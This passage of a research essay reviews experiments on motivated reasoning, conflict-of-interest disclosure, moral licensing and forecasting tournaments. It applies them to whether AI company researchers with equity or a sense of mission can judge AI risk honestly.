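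The kind of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. Some agents received a flat $9, some received more if their client got a good price, and some depended on the client to reward them afterwards with up to $10 of "future business". Pay did affect what agents told their clients. Those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other two groups. In two-thirds of the changes they suggested, they told the client to push for an even better price, so they weren't being independent.

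Moore and colleagues suggest that money may not change private beliefs because it gives people an obvious explanation for taking a side. Someone who argues for a client out of loyalty lacks that explanation and may come to believe the argument. If that is right, an AI researcher who admits that she is there for the money may judge the company more clearly than a colleague who is there for other reasons. But the experiment gives this idea little support. It had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. In the second experiment, a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client had no significant effect either.

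Some of the bias may also come from memory rather than loyalty. The agents had just been thinking of reasons for a high or low price and had seen their client's figure, so both were fresh in their minds. The role still had an effect after the team controlled for the client's figure, so that figure alone cannot explain the bias. The distinction may not matter much for an AI company's employees, because someone who spends her days explaining to journalists, recruits or regulators why the company is right to build AGI will have those reasons ready when she asks herself whether it is.

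### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it. For example, an employee who writes that her company's latest model is safe can first state that she owns shares in the company, so that readers can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally do not discount advice enough even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Advisers who have declared a conflict may also exaggerate more, partly because they expect people to discount what they say and partly because they feel that being open entitles them to.

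In an invented example, an adviser earns more if a client overestimates the value of a jar of coins. She thinks it holds $10. If she keeps her interest secret, she says $12 and the client believes her. If she discloses it, she says $16, and the client, now suspicious, takes off $2. The client's estimate is then $14, further from the truth than it would have been without disclosure. Disclosure would have helped if the client had taken off $5 and estimated $11.

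Cain and colleagues (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran further studies of both reasons for exaggerating. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment with real coin jars in which the advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers must compete for clients. Reputation may restrain a well-known AI researcher in the same way, but it works best when people can later check a claim, and nobody can yet check one about the chance of catastrophe.

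Experiments at other laboratories have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the argument fits those of Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, whose agents gave biased estimates in private even when they earned more by being honest, and so probably believed those estimates. Even if a sincere adviser discloses her conflict of interest, she can't tell readers how much to correct for it, because she underestimates her own bias.

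This doesn't justify keeping the shares secret, because a reader who doesn't know about them will make no allowance for them. But declaring them does nothing to improve the owner's judgement, and it may leave both her and her readers thinking that they have dealt with the problem.

### Whether high stakes cure bias

Economists have often objected that people in experiments are careless because so little depends on their answers. Someone deciding whether to help build a technology that might kill everyone has much more reason to think carefully.

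Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the general form of this objection with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. They measured four common errors: neglecting how rare something is when interpreting evidence, being swayed by a number they had just seen, failing to think through hypothetical cases, and giving the intuitive but wrong answer to a trick question. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned the usual laboratory rates, and some could earn a hundred times as much, more than a month's income. Students offered the highest pay took 40% longer to answer, but their performance improved slightly or not at all, and no task came close to being error-free.

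These students had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so the results do not directly show how stakes affect wishful thinking. They do show that effort is not enough when people don't know what they are doing wrong, as Kunda also thought. The experiment also paid students for accuracy, whereas an AI employee's shares do not pay her more for being right about catastrophe. Even if higher rewards for accuracy worked better than they did in Nairobi, equity would not provide them.

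In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which a total of 1,714 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Paying people more for correct answers reduced the effect only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer.

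Wishful thinking disappeared when the patterns meant gaining money instead of losing it. Engelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that negative emotions such as anxiety are an important cause of it. If the same holds for AI, fear of catastrophe might distort people's judgement more than the hope of getting rich. People outside AI companies would then be prone to the bias too, because they have just as much reason to hope that the technology won't kill them.

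An employee who has planned a house or a charitable donation around her shares may feel that she would be losing something, not just missing a gain, if she concluded that she had to resign. But bias does not depend on anxiety, since agents on a flat fee in the company-sale experiments were biased even though they stood to lose nothing, whatever the company was worth. Taking someone's side and dreading an outcome seem to be separate sources of bias, and an AI researcher could be subject to both.

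### From students and auditors to researchers with shares

There is no sign that training or seniority makes professionals immune to this bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at 12 American law schools, note earlier findings that both lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and self-serving when they represent a client. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) reports over-optimism only among people assigned a role in which they had long experience. Babcock and colleagues explain that experience might teach a lawyer little about her bias because she could discover it only by repeatedly going to trial and doing worse than she expected, and even then she might well blame the judges.

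There is similar evidence from real negotiations. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review a study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable with their own. Each side tended to choose comparisons that favoured its own case, and this bias was related to failures to agree. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that this was not an experiment. But people who work in AI can also choose their comparisons. An employee asked whether her company is careful can compare it with its most reckless competitor or with aircraft makers, and get opposite answers.

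The bias could be larger at AI companies than in the laboratory, because the questions are vaguer than the value of a lawsuit, which leaves more room to justify what one wants to believe. Researchers also hold their roles for years, among colleagues in the same role. But the bias could also be smaller, because researchers have more time to think than the students, who had half an hour with an opponent. Researchers can also read their critics and may work with people whose job is to find fault with their conclusions.

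How much equity adds is unknown. In the company-sale experiments, paying agents $3 or $10 made no measurable difference, but that is little evidence about shares worth more than a house. The Nairobi experiment offered large sums, but for correct answers. Margalit and Shayo's investment experiment is still the closest match, because the money was real and the investors owned it. But the sum was only £50, and the investors weren't asked to judge the company that had given it to them.

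The experiments apply equally to people on the other side of the argument. Buyers' agents were no more objective than sellers' agents, and both the drivers and the motorcyclists had a case to win. Someone who runs a charity whose donors expect it to warn about AI also has a role, so he too should list the weaknesses in his own case.

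## Experiments on identity, group loyalty and a sense of mission

The hired agents and the students who played motorcyclists had known their side for less than an hour, and had no reason to care about it afterwards. Many people who work on AI chose their side because they believed in it, and their closest friends may be on it too. Experiments on political loyalty show how such an attachment can affect how people interpret evidence. Research on people who feel called to their work is more relevant to whether a mission can also keep them honest.

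### Skin cream and gun control

Identity-protective reasoning is motivated reasoning that aims to protect a person's standing in their group or their self-image. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three psychologists argue that it can serve a person's interests. An ordinary American's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can make friends who disagree trust her less, so she gains more by agreeing with them than by being right. Kahan's team expected people who are good with numbers to be especially good at finding reasons to agree with their friends, and so to be the most biased.

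Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. The participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. The average score was 3.7. Each participant then saw one of four versions of a table. Two versions gave the results of a trial of a skin cream. The other two compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The four numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. One gun-control version looked like this:

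| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Most people compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. Kahan's team picked numbers for which both shortcuts give the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains that the right method is to compare proportions. Crime went up in 223 / (223 + 75) = 75% of the cities with a ban and in 107 / (107 + 21) = 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better in this invented data.

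Overall, 59% of participants misread the table. When it was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. About 75% of those who scored seven or more on the numeracy test, roughly the top tenth, read the table correctly. When it was about gun control, only 57% of the top tenth did.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who scored seven on numeracy with people who scored three. Among those who scored seven, people whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics clashed with it. Among those who scored three, the gap was 25 points. More numerate people were much more likely to find the right answer when it fitted their politics, but hardly more likely when it didn't.

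Their explanation is that nearly everyone misreads the table at first. People who like the wrong answer stop there, while those who dislike it look again, and the numerate ones find the mistake. On this account, skilled people check the numbers only when the result is unwelcome, rather than twisting them. An AI researcher might do the same by rerunning an alarming safety test three times but accepting a reassuring one at once.

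The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. Only about 55 people in the top tenth can have seen a gun-control version, so the finding depended heavily on a small group.

### What survived replication

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, count one success, six failures and three mixed results among other teams' attempts to repeat the experiment. The success was *I’ll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), an Australian study of climate change. One of the failures, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, asked Western Europeans about immigration. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Americans tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans read the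 tables equally well, so there was no bias for numeracy to increase.

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) published their analysis plan in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, and reviewers disagree about the result. Stagnaro's team classes it as mixed, while the philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the failed replications.

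Kahan and Peters objected that the samples in the early failed replications were too small and did not represent the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore checked with a member of the original team that their planned sample would be large and representative enough. In January 2022 they showed 2,355 Americans the numbers from the original study, presented as evidence about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

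People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, but numeracy helped them just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original subject, political fit made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though chance could explain that contrast.

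The claim that ability makes the bias worse now has little support. The bias itself still appeared, though it was smaller, and ability did not reduce it across the five topics. These results give no reason to assume that AI researchers' intelligence makes them more prone to fooling themselves than other people, or that it protects them. The participants, though, were members of the public reading one table with nothing at stake, and presumably few had the statistical training that is routine in AI research.

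Kahan's argument about incentives also fits AI researchers less well than voters, whose individual mistakes about an issue like gun control have almost no effect. If a safety researcher misjudges a model, her company may release it as a result, so she has a reason to get the answer right, though she also wants her colleagues' good opinion.

### Whether different starting beliefs explain the bias

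Many experiments on political bias describe the same research methods to everyone but vary the finding. Participants rate the methods more highly when the finding suits their side, and the experimenters conclude that participants' wishes have affected their judgement. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design "outcome switching" and argue that the conclusion often does not follow. People on opposite political sides usually start with different factual beliefs, and anyone should be more doubtful of a study that contradicts what they already have good reason to think, just as they should doubt a thermometer that reads 60°C in an ordinary living room.

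Political scientists have raised the same problem in research on public opinion, where honest disagreement about which sources are credible could produce the same results as wishful thinking. They claim that such experiments can't show how common wishful thinking is, not that it is rare.

Suppose an employee is 80% confident that her company's new model is safe, and an outside critic is only 20% confident. Both read the result of the same test. Both think there is a 50% chance that the test is sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case it is equally likely to give either answer. If the test finds the model dangerous, Bayes' rule gives the employee's new confidence that the test is sound:

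(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 29%

If it finds the model safe, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

| | Employee | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model is safe, before the test | 80% | 20% |
| **If the test finds the model safe** | | |
| Confidence that the test is sound | 62% | 29% |
| Confidence that the model is safe | 92% | 43% |
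| **If the test finds the model dangerous** | | |
| Confidence that the test is sound | 29% | 62% |
| Confidence that the model is safe | 57% | 8% |

Both people trust the test about twice as much when it agrees with them, so each could accuse the other of bias, although neither wants a particular answer. They still become more confident that the model is safe after a reassuring result, which triples their odds, and less confident after an alarming one, which divides their odds by three. If the employee were still 80% confident after an alarming result, her starting belief would not justify this, because she would be giving the test less weight than her own assumptions require.

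The objection is weaker against the table experiments, because participants only had to say what the table showed and did not have to believe it. Even so, someone who is sure that gun bans fail might reasonably recheck a calculation that seems to show they work. Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for this by including people's prior beliefs in their analysis. Political fit still made a difference of 8 points, and agreement with prior beliefs made a separate difference of 6. Survey questions measure beliefs crudely, so some of the 8 points may come from prior beliefs that the survey missed. Thaler's results are harder to explain by prior beliefs, because his participants had considered the two possible messages equally likely.

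In the AI example, the objection shows that the employee may have read this test fairly. It does not explain how she became 80% confident in the first place, and wishful thinking may have contributed.

### Zookeepers and the price of a calling

People with a mission have a group to defend, but they also have a purpose against which they can judge their employer. The argument that a mission protects people's values depends largely on this.

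The management researchers Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson studied this in zookeepers, who do dirty work for low pay with little chance of promotion and so probably don't do it for the money. Longreads describes people volunteering for years and moving across the country to get these jobs. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) drew hypotheses from interviews with American keepers, then tested them in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos. More than 900 took part and 82% of them had degrees, according to a summary by ACCIONA, a Spanish infrastructure company.

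Zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work and identified more closely with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, personal time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

In a news release from Brigham Young University, where he taught, Thompson called it alarming that keepers with a stronger sense of calling earned less. He suggested that managers might pay them less because they know such people won't quit. But badly paid keepers may also come to see the work as a calling to explain to themselves why they stay. Or keepers who felt no calling may have stayed only if their zoo paid them well. A single survey can't show how much each explanation contributes.

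Thompson also said that keepers with a calling may become "a thorn in management's side". They feel moral outrage at decisions they disagree with, where another employee might only be disappointed. They adapt less easily to change and are more critical of their colleagues when problems arise.

These findings give some support to the idea that a sense of mission helps people stay honest. If it simply made them loyal to their employer, the most devoted keepers should have been the least critical of their zoos. But the survey measured the standards that keepers reported holding, and someone can hold a high standard without acting on it. A calling can also make a keeper's complaints less effective, because a manager who knows that she will never leave the animals risks little by ignoring her outrage.

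Unlike a zookeeper, who gives up money by staying out of devotion, an AI researcher who stays may be earning more than she could anywhere else. Her mission and her pay both favour staying, so it is hard for anyone, including her, to tell which is keeping her there. The zookeeper study can't show what a calling does to people in her position. If an AI company did exploit a researcher's devotion, it would probably ask for something other than low pay, such as weekend work or silence about a problem that might embarrass the company.

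### Whether doing good permits doing worse

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good then allow themselves to do something worse. A researcher who gave up a career in finance to work on AI safety might feel that she had already done her share, and be less troubled about keeping quiet when her company breaks a promise. Theories of consistency predict instead that the sacrifice would lead her to see herself as someone who puts safety first, and that she would speak up to stay consistent with that self-image.

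In the best-known experiment on licensing, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some people a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These people then made more discriminatory choices about who suited a job than the others did. The effect was large, with the two groups' averages differing by 0.87 standard deviations (d = 0.87). A replication with over 3,000 people at many laboratories found an effect of only 0.15. Another early experiment found that people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity afterwards. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated that experiment with 105, 150 and then 940 people in *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) and found no licensing.

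Two early meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, nevertheless found an average effect of just over 0.3. Such averages are too high if researchers publish only the experiments that worked. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the larger set of studies. They first corrected some errors, including the effect from an experiment on green shopping, which the earlier team had entered as above 3 when it was about 0.5. They then applied two corrections for missing studies.

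The first method relies on the fact that a small study needs a big effect to reach statistical significance. If researchers have left small studies that found nothing unpublished, the remaining small studies will show bigger effects than the large ones do. Kuper and Bott fitted a line through this relationship to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would find, which was −0.05. The second method estimates how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published and adjusts the average accordingly, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the first figure was too low and the second too high.

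*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included studies of consistency, which the earlier meta-analyses had left out. Across 217 results from 31,242 people, the average effect of a first good act on later behaviour was close to zero. Licensing appeared in studies where the second act was bad, such as cheating, but it disappeared after the first of Kuper and Bott's corrections. Consistency appeared in studies that made a small request to do good and then a larger one. In one of these, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood.

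Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer a possible reason why moral licensing varies between experiments. They sorted 115 experiments by whether anyone was watching the participants, and found that licensing was much stronger when the experimenter could see what people did. They suggest that people who have shown others that they are good can behave a little worse and still keep their reputation.

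In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency.

| Studies | Results pooled | Average effect | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing studies (Kuper and Bott) | 76 | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
| Second act was bad (Ferguson and colleagues) | 67 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Small good request, then a larger one (Ferguson and colleagues) | 37 | −0.44 | No sign of missing studies |
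| Someone was clearly watching (Rotella and colleagues) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nobody was watching (Rotella and colleagues) | About 70 | 0.13 | About 0 |

The figure of 0.51 comes from only 546 people, and its range of uncertainty runs from zero to 0.79.

A correction for publication bias can only estimate what unpublished studies found. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided relying on such an estimate by repeating randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing and 4% consistency. Of the 25 replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither. But all the replications took place online, where nobody was watching, so they do not test Rotella and colleagues' explanation.

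There is little evidence that doing a good deed makes people behave worse later when nobody is watching. It may do so when others are watching, but the evidence for that is thin. There is somewhat better evidence that one good deed makes people more likely to agree to another, but this doesn't show that they would be more likely to refuse to take part in a bad one. Nearly all of these experiments also measure behaviour soon after a trivial good deed, so they are a weak basis for predicting how someone will behave over a career.

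Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results in which people first did, remembered or imagined something bad. They found no reliable tendency to go on behaving badly. When the second act was a chance to do good, people were somewhat more helpful than others (0.27), as if making up for what they had done. This counts against the common fear that one small compromise at work leads to the next. But the participants knew the first act was wrong, and an employee who has persuaded herself that a compromise was reasonable won't feel she has anything to make up for.

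### When a mission protects values

The zookeepers could judge their zoos because their first loyalty was to something other than the zoo. A researcher who joined an AI company to prevent harm from AI can judge the company in the same way. But if her mission becomes helping the company win, because she believes its rivals would be worse, anything that slows the company down will look like harm to the mission, and she will have no independent standard for judging the company. She could easily move from the first mission to the second without noticing, because helping a careful company win is a plausible way to prevent harm. To check whether this has happened, she could ask herself whether she would be pleased if a competitor solved an important safety problem first.

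It also matters whether colleagues treat a factual belief as a sign of membership. Kahan and colleagues stress that this is rare, and that people of all political sides agree about antibiotics because nobody's friendships depend on what they believe about them. A group united by a value, such as telling the public the truth about risks, can let its members disagree about how large the risks are. If members must believe that their company's plan will work, anyone who finds evidence against the plan has to choose between accepting it and keeping her friends. Groups that campaign against AI companies can make the same mistake, for example by treating a low estimate of the danger as a betrayal.

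If Rotella and colleagues are right about reputation, a mission is most likely to make people behave less well in front of those who already admire them for it. A researcher famous for her caution may get away with a careless decision that her colleagues would question in anyone else. Donnelly and colleagues list other conditions that researchers have proposed. Licensing may be more likely after good deeds that required no sacrifice, or when people think about the progress they have made. Consistency may be more likely after deeds that did require sacrifice, or when people think about their commitment to a goal. If so, a researcher who reminds herself how much she has already done for safety is at greater risk than one who reminds herself what she promised to do. Donnelly and colleagues say that these conditions are poorly understood. So few of the original findings replicated that the proposed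 conditions are little more than guesses.

A very large mission could do most damage by making wrongdoing seem right, and none of these experiments covers this. Suppose a researcher believes that her company's success would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, and misleading a regulator to help the company may seem minor by comparison. She thinks that misleading the regulator is the right thing to do, whereas in licensing people reward themselves for past goodness. Robert Wilson's patriotic fever at Los Alamos was a similar state of mind.

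Her arithmetic is correct, but nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure, and everything that makes her want to stay at the company also gives her a reason to overestimate that figure. She also leaves out what would happen if employees of every AI company reasoned this way and regulators could no longer believe any of them. She would be safer if she had decided before joining that she would not do certain things for the mission, such as lying to a regulator, however high her estimate became.

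## Forecasting tournaments and how calibration is measured and trained

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on questions such as whether an AI model will pass a certain mathematics test by the end of the year, and the organisers score them once they know the answers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a way to find out who gives more accurate estimates, and on which topics. People who work on AI hold opinions on questions like these, but also on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether one company's success would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million.

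### Scoring a forecast

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance to each of five AI milestones, and two of them occur. She was off by 0.9 on those two and by 0.1 on the other three, so she scores

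(2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.1²) / 5 = 1.65 / 5 = 0.33

A colleague who said 40% every time scores

(2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 5 = 1.20 / 5 = 0.24

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think. Someone who believes an event has probability p but announces q can expect to score

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when she announces p. If she thinks the chance of an accident is 30% but says 10% to please her manager, she should expect a score 0.04 worse. The rule doesn't help someone who has sincerely talked herself into 10%. She will discover the mistake only after scoring badly on enough questions.

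In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) split the Brier score into calibration error minus resolution plus variability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities a person states and how often the events given those probabilities happen. Resolution measures how well the person separates events that happen from those that don't. Variability depends only on the events, so if two out of five occur, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for every forecaster.

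| Forecasts for the five milestones | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 70% for the two that occurred, 20% for the rest | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Someone who gives every milestone a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 40% of them happen, even if they have no idea which ones will.

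Five questions are also too few to show that the engineer is poorly calibrated. If each milestone really had a 10% chance and they were independent, two or more would still occur about 8% of the time. AI milestones aren't independent, because one good model can reach several at once, so the chance of two or more could be higher than that.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence, began a tournament in which five university groups forecast world politics. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which beat the others two years in a row. Its volunteers, mostly American men with degrees, forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could revise a forecast as often as they liked until the question closed.

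The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. At the end of the first year, the project put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

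The table shows average scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The scores use Brier's original formula, which adds the errors on "yes" and "no", so a forecast on a yes-or-no question scores double what it would under the method in the example above.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
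| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The training had a modest effect, but it is surprising that 45 minutes made any difference eight or ten months later. Working in a team helped more. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, they should have fallen back towards the average afterwards. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that for two years in a row they did not. The elite teams' contribution is harder to judge, because the project kept no equally good forecasters outside them for comparison.

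Even these well-trained forecasters were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied which habits correlated with accuracy among 743 of the forecasters. How often people revised their forecasts correlated most strongly (0.49). Time spent thinking came next among the habits (0.30), ahead of intelligence and political knowledge (0.22 each).

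Part of the link between frequent revision and accuracy is mechanical, since someone who updates a forecast in a question's last week has more news to go on. The link disappeared when the researchers scored only first forecasts. Revising often is a good way to end up right, but these data don't show that frequent revisers have better judgement to begin with.

Open-mindedness, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view, had a correlation of only 0.10 with forecasting accuracy, although it ought to be the best protection against motivated reasoning. That figure may understate its value, because open-mindedness was measured with a seven-item questionnaire on which nearly everyone rated themselves highly.

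A larger reason for caution in applying these results to AI companies is that the forecasters had no stake in the events they predicted, such as whether Berlusconi resigned. The project paid them a flat $150 or $250 a season however well they did, and the closest thing they had to a personal interest was a place on the leaderboard. The experiments show that people can learn to correct honest mistakes, but not whether the same training works on someone who badly wants a particular answer.

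### Answering to other people

Leaderboards and teammates also made the forecasters accountable, and accountability can improve judgement or worsen it. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it helps under rather narrow conditions. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to someone whose view they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the reasoning behind the opinion.

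When people know what their audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view, which saves them the effort of thinking. Those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending what they said, which fits Kunda's finding that warning people they will have to justify a judgement works only if the warning comes before they see the evidence.

Reporting to a manager who is known to want a release by Friday is the wrong kind of accountability for a safety researcher in nearly every respect. She would probably do better explaining her reasoning to an outside reviewer who had not yet said anything about the model, provided she knew about the review before she ran the tests.

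Blaming people for their last mistake is another poor form of accountability. Mellers, Stone and their co-authors describe how intelligence analysts become more willing to raise an alarm after missing an attack, and less willing after a false alarm such as Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". They propose that an organisation publicly commit to scoring its forecasts over many years. An AI company could do the same with its safety team's predictions, so that one embarrassing launch delay would not determine how boldly the team spoke next time.

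### Four months of argument about extinction

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war about threats to humanity up to 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

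Forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the Institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately guessed what other participants would forecast. This gave participants a reason to understand one another. But someone who is good at guessing the crowd's opinion may share its mistakes, and Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that attending to an audience's views does not encourage independent thought.

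Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence. It is easier to explain if they looked for support for their existing views when there was little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

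The contrast between near and distant forecasts need not reflect poor judgement, because someone who thinks AI will be harmless in 2024 and deadly by 2060 should give ordinary answers about 2024. Misjudging the other participants is stronger evidence of it, since they were available to ask, and we would expect it from people who mostly discuss AI with those who agree with them.

The debate had practical problems. Participants recalled arguing with mostly anonymous teammates through slow comment threads. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came.

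A smaller project in 2023 removed many of these excuses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists worried about AI risk spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

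The sceptics started from the assumption that big changes usually come slowly, while the worried group started from the number of animal species that had died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The Institute suggested motivated reasoning as one possible cause of the deadlock but did not test for it, and Little showed that a persistent difference in starting assumptions can look the same as motivated reasoning.

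Selection also makes the comparison less reliable. About 42% of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The 3% figure therefore comes from AI specialists who were willing to spend months discussing human extinction, and specialists as a whole might well give a different one.

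Estimates of very small probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds estimated extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities.

### Who underestimated AI

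By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI progress, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
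| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But the specialists did not show better judgement on everything. Their forecasts for green technology were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in a technology seem simply to expect more of it, which happened to make their error smaller on AI.

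Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical member of either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a single person's forecast.

The Institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose forecasts for the rest of the century to believe. But it found that people with good short-term records gave much the same range of answers on extinction as people with bad ones.

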